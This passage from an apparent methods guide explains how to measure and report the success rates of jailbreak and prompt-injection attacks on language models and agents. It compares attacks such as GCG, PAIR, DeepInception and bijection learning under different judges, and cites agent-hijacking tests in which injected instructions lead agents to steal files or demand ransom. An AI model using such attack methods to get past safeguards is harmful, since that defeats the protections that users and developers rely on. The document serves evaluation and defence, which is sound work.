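Most tests need both a precise average and some information about repeated attempts. Giving 100 responses to every request would provide both, but it would spend most of the budget on requests that almost always get the same result. A two-stage plan costs less:

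1. Before collecting any data, draw a random subset of the list.
2. Send every request about five times in each condition, and use these responses for the average rates, V and W.
3. Send each request in the random subset another 100 times in each condition, whatever happened in the previous step. These responses give the any-of-100 rates and a basis for forecasting beyond 100 attempts.
4. Do the same for every other request that flipped (gave both harmful and harmless responses) in either condition. These responses show which requests are most vulnerable to repeated attempts.

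Suppose the list has 300 requests with p distributed as in the Beta example, and the random subset has 40. This example covers only the attack. The first 1,500 responses estimate the average rate with a standard error of 1.0 point. About 96 requests flip, and about 13 of them are already in the subset. The whole plan takes roughly 13,800 responses, whereas sampling every request 100 times would take 30,000. The any-of-100 rate is less precise under this plan, with a standard error of about 6 points, because it comes from only 40 requests.

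The tester has to report the random subset and the other flipped requests separately, because the flipped requests are not typical. In the example, their average p is about 20%, twice the average for the whole list. Their success rate in the first five responses is even higher, about 31%, because some flipped only through a lucky success. Only the new responses give a fair estimate of p for the flipped requests.

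Following up only the flipped requests would also miss much of the risk. About 68% of the requests have no successes in the first five tries, but their average p is 5%, and they account for about a third of all harmful responses. Broadwater and Broadwater found hundreds of such requests in their longer run. The random subset lets a tester estimate how many there are.

To get a single figure from the second stage, a tester can weight each group by its share of the full list. The requests that flipped make up 32% of the list and have an average p of 20.3%. The requests in the random subset that did not flip represent the other 68% and have an average p of about 5.1%. The weighted average is 0.32 × 20.3% + 0.68 × 5.1%, or about 10%, which matches the true rate for the whole list. If the second-stage rate for the random subset differs from its first-stage rate by more than chance would explain,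 the service or the judge has probably changed between the stages.

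## Comparing and reporting published rates

A published attack success rate can be high because the attack is strong, because it had many tries or because the judge was lenient. Before comparing it with another rate, a reader needs to find out:

- whether the percentage counts responses, requests or whole runs of an attack that makes many calls
- whether repeated attempts send the same text again or try new wording
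- who or what picks the response that counts
- which judge gave the verdict, and with what cutoff
- how often plain requests succeeded with the same number of tries

These details can be hard to find. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation.

### When two rates measure the same thing

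Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful if two conditions are met. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the probabilities the rates estimate are worth comparing. To define these probabilities, a tester has to specify what counts as a success, what wider set of requests the test requests represent, what the attacker knows and can do, and how results for individual responses combine into one result per request. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a good estimate of its probability. A rate measured on requests that aren't really harmful fails this condition, however many requests are tested.

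Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues' own attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests, and GCG succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. It collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked one of them for the judge. GCG, which adds optimized text to the request, got a single response to its final prompt. The comparison is therefore between an any-of-392 rate and a single-try rate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG would succeed if any of 392 of its intermediate prompts worked.

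The 89% puts only loose bounds on how often a single try succeeds. A request that counts as broken after k tries had between 1 and k harmful responses, so an any-of-k rate of A means that between A/k and A of all responses were harmful. For Generation Exploitation, that range is 0.2% to 89%, assuming the scoring model made no mistakes. GCG's 31% lies well inside this range, so either attack could be better on a single try.

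Measurement validity can fail even if both rates come from the same judge, because the judge's error rates may differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful output.

These conditions apply only to comparisons between rates. A tester who only wants to know whether a weakness exists doesn't need a rate, because one working attack is enough to show that it does.

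### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark shows how much the evaluation method can change a ranking. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 requests for each model, and scored the results with their keyword rule, trained classifier and rubric judge. The table averages the three models, so each percentage is out of 150 request-model pairs. The second column gives the maximum number of responses the target model could generate per request.

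| Attack | Responses | Keyword rule | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
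| Plain request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first under the keyword rule and the classifier but last under the rubric judge. A response that only translates the request back into English counts as a success under the keyword rule because it contains no refusal phrase. Of the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had picked for the classifier, 31 were translations of this kind. The attack's success rate is 83 points higher than that of plain requests under the keyword rule and 5 points lower under the rubric judge.

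No conversion factor could turn one judge's rates into another's. Switching from the classifier to the rubric judge lowers the measured success rate of translation from 62.7% to 2.7% but raises that of DeepInception, which places the request in a story, from 0% to 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such disagreements don't show which judge is wrong, because the judges may define success differently. Determining which is wrong would require human labels for the individual responses.

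The three procedures also differed in how they selected responses. When an attack produced several, the keyword rule counted a success if any of them passed. The classifier judged only the response that the scoring model had selected, while the rubric judge scored them all and kept the highest score. Two columns can therefore differ because of how responses were selected as well as how they were judged. Judging every response creates more chances for a false positive, and a scoring model may fail to select the only response that worked.

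The rubric judge wasn't independent of the attacks, because the same model, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasion attack's prompts and guided PAIR's search. An attack that searches for responses that a particular judge scores highly may do well under that judge without getting more harmful help. Persuasion ranked first under the rubric judge, but PAIR ranked only sixth, so the overlap doesn't explain the whole ranking.

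### How a change of protocol reversed a ranking

In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues kept the rubric judge but changed the number and arrangement of tries for two attacks.

| Protocol | DeepInception | Rewriting | Rewriting's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches, up to five rounds each) | 32 points |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search, up to five rounds) | −50 points |

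With 50 requests, each difference has a margin of error of roughly 17 to 19 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. But Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs and do not claim statistical significance.

The revised protocol allows both attacks at most five responses, but it also cuts rewriting from five starting points to one. Each new version of the request builds on the previous one, so a search that starts badly may never reach wording that works. The experiment can't show how much of the drop from 64% to 16% came from fewer responses and how much from fewer starting points. A third version with five one-round searches would have helped, because it also gives five responses but keeps all the starting points. Rewriting also uses extra calls to reword requests and check for refusals, so the two attacks still didn't use equal computation.

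The change to DeepInception is easier to interpret because only the number of responses increased. If every request had a 32% chance of success per try, at least one of five tries would have succeeded for 85% of them. The measured 66% is lower, as expected when some requests are harder than others.

Neither protocol shows which attack is better in general. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, which would show where one attack overtakes the other.

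### Attacks with many settings

Most attacks have settings of their own, such as the number of rounds or the choice of template, and many papers report results for only a few combinations. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two more figures. Their Variant Sensitivity Measure is

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate

over all the settings tested. It is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one setting broke.

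The PAIR test used three templates and one to three rounds. The bijection learning test used 36 combinations of settings. Bijection learning teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. Both tests used 100 HarmBench requests.

| Attack and model | Best setting | Mean of all settings | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
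| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A developer who saw only the best rate for Llama 3.1 8B, 17%, would not know that 43% of the requests had succeeded under at least one setting.

Union Coverage is an any-of-k rate in which each try uses a different setting, so it rises with the number of settings. On Mistral, PAIR's three templates together broke 88% of requests and the best one alone broke 69%, from which Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates break different requests. Three runs of the best template would probably also have broken more than 69%, and would have broken 97% if all requests were equally hard and the runs independent. Running one template three times would show whether using different templates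 breaks more requests than repeating one. The judge's false alarms also accumulate over 36 settings, as they do over repeated tries.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure depends on which settings the tester includes. On Mistral, the three PAIR templates average 59% with three rounds. Leaving out the versions with fewer rounds would therefore cut the measure from 0.43 to 0.14, although the attack is the same. Including many settings that no attacker would choose can make a reliable attack look fragile.

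The bijection results on Mistral also need a plain-request control. The best setting, with an 81% success rate, leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the model receives the request in ordinary English after an example of the "code". Among the 30 settings that did change letters, the best reached 28% and the average was 6%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found that Mistral 7B failed to refuse 63% of plain harmful requests, so a large part of the 81% may not be due to the attack.

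### Government tests by number of attempts

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports a test of prompt injection against an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks were designed to make the agent carry out one of five unauthorized tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. The testers repeated the same attacks, so the increase came from variation in the agent's behavior.

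In the post, "baseline" means the strongest older attack, which succeeded 11% of the time, rather than a control with no attack. The testers worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this particular model, and tried them on tasks they had held back during development. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A published rate may therefore be low only because the attacks were old.

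About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model. That result is weak evidence about any one model, because an average of about 19,000 attempts would almost guarantee a success even if each had only a 1 in 6,000 chance. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, which is more informative if the models faced similar numbers of attempts. Participants devised new attacks as they went, so the results reflect human ingenuity as well as the models' randomness. The post gives no attack-free rate.

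For prompt injection, an attack-free control would give the agent the same task and documents without the malicious instruction. An agent in this control would probably almost never email a user's files to a stranger and delete the originals, so for actions this unusual, omitting the control matters less than it does for jailbreaks. Omitting it matters more for actions that an agent might take anyway, such as opening a link.

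### Developers' tests by number of attempts

Anthropic has published several prompt-injection rates for more than one number of attempts. The table includes figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the multi-attempt rate that would follow from the single-attempt rate if every test case were equally hard and the attempts were independent.

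| Model | One attempt | More attempts | If all cases were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% within 25 | practically 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | practically 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

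For Opus 4.5, the equal-difficulty assumption is nearly right at 10 attempts but badly wrong at 100. A reader who has only the 10-attempt rate can't tell where the curve will flatten.

Attack success rates also depend on the model's environment and safeguards. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. Comparing results with and without safeguards shows how much the safeguards help, but both results are measured under attack, so neither is a plain-request baseline.

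Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares models at 15 attempts. According to Schneier, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's single-attempt rate, 3.1%, was also higher than Opus 5's 15-attempt rate. Unequal attempt budgets are a problem when they favor the model that comes out ahead, but here the smaller budget favors Sol, so the comparison still supports the conclusion that Opus 5 resisted these attacks better.

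The same figures can't establish a trend on their own. The security firm Gray Swan supplied the tests behind both the 33.6% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 within ten attempts and the 5.5% rate for Opus 4.8 within 15. The second figure appears in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The drop measures progress only if the attacks, scenarios and safeguards stayed the same. A reader also needs to know whether ten attempts means one attack repeated ten times or ten different attacks, because a developer could block a single repeated text much more easily.

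The Decoder's title refers to another result, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of similar scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, by the same calculation as for zero successes in repeated tries. This limit applies only to attackers like the one in the test.

A success rate reported with a number of attempts may be a per-attempt rate rather than an any-of-k rate. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If every environment received 100 attacks, the share of environments with at least one success could have been anything from 1.4% to 100%.

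The system card for Opus 4.8 reports both kinds of rate, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The 31.5% in the title is the share of attempts that succeeded, and safeguards reduced it to 0.5%. With safeguards on and the model's extended thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. The article contrasts this with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which reports a robustness score against known attacks on connectors (links to outside services). A higher score is better, so a reader has to subtract it from 100% before comparing it with an attack success rate, and the two figures would still cover different attacks.

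None of these rates describes the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results about as good as Opus 5's or better on every prompt-injection test it includes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

### What a report should contain

Government testers have also found that small changes in method can have a large effect on results, as UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, notes in an account of joint testing by several countries. Testers can't predict which comparison a later reader will want to make, so a report needs enough detail for someone else to recalculate the result. It should give:

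- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, and the system prompt, sampling settings and safeguards
- the requests, how the testers chose them, and the policy that makes them harmful
- what counts as an attempt, what changes between attempts, and every attack setting tried
- the number of responses per request in each condition, any extra model calls, and the rule for stopping early
- how the testers picked the response that counted, if they didn't count them all
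- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff, and its error rates for each condition and each target model
- plain-request results with one try and with as many tries as the attack had
- per-response and any-of-k rates, with intervals that account for repeated responses to the same request
- the number of harmful responses to each request in each condition

Readers can use the counts in the last item to recalculate the per-response rate, the any-of-k rate for any smaller k, the flip rate and the intervals, and to see which requests succeed without the attack. The table needs only one row per request. If the attack adapts to refusals, the order of attempts also matters, so each row should include the attempt on which the request first succeeded. Testers often can't recover details they didn't log. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because they couldn't answer their questions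 with the data logged in earlier work.

A summary can still be short, as in this invented example: "On 200 requests with 20 responses each, the judge flagged as harmful 9.4% of responses under the attack and 2.1% of responses to plain requests, a difference of 7.3 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.8). It flagged at least one of the 20 responses for 46% of requests under the attack and 14% without it."

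### What to withhold

Counts per request don't help anyone carry out an attack, whereas a full log contains both working attack prompts and harmful responses. But researchers can use the full log to relabel the responses, check that repeated attempts differed, and rerun the attack on a new model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls.

Publishing the prompts that broke the most robust model in a test could expose many other models, even after that model's developer has fixed the problem. In the competition that CAISI described, attacks that worked on more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. Publishing working prompts would also make the test less useful, because developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts, and a later low rate might reflect only that training.

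Testers can publish most of the reporting list without these risks. Nguyen and colleagues printed all 50 of their requests and the rubric judge's full instructions, but no usable harmful responses. For attacks that are already public, naming the code version and settings is usually enough. Testers can give new attack prompts and the flagged responses to the affected developers and a few outside reviewers, then publish the prompts later if they no longer work on current models.

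Withholding the responses means readers have to trust the labels. An outside reviewer could reduce this problem by relabeling a random sample from each condition and publishing the error rates, without releasing any of the responses.
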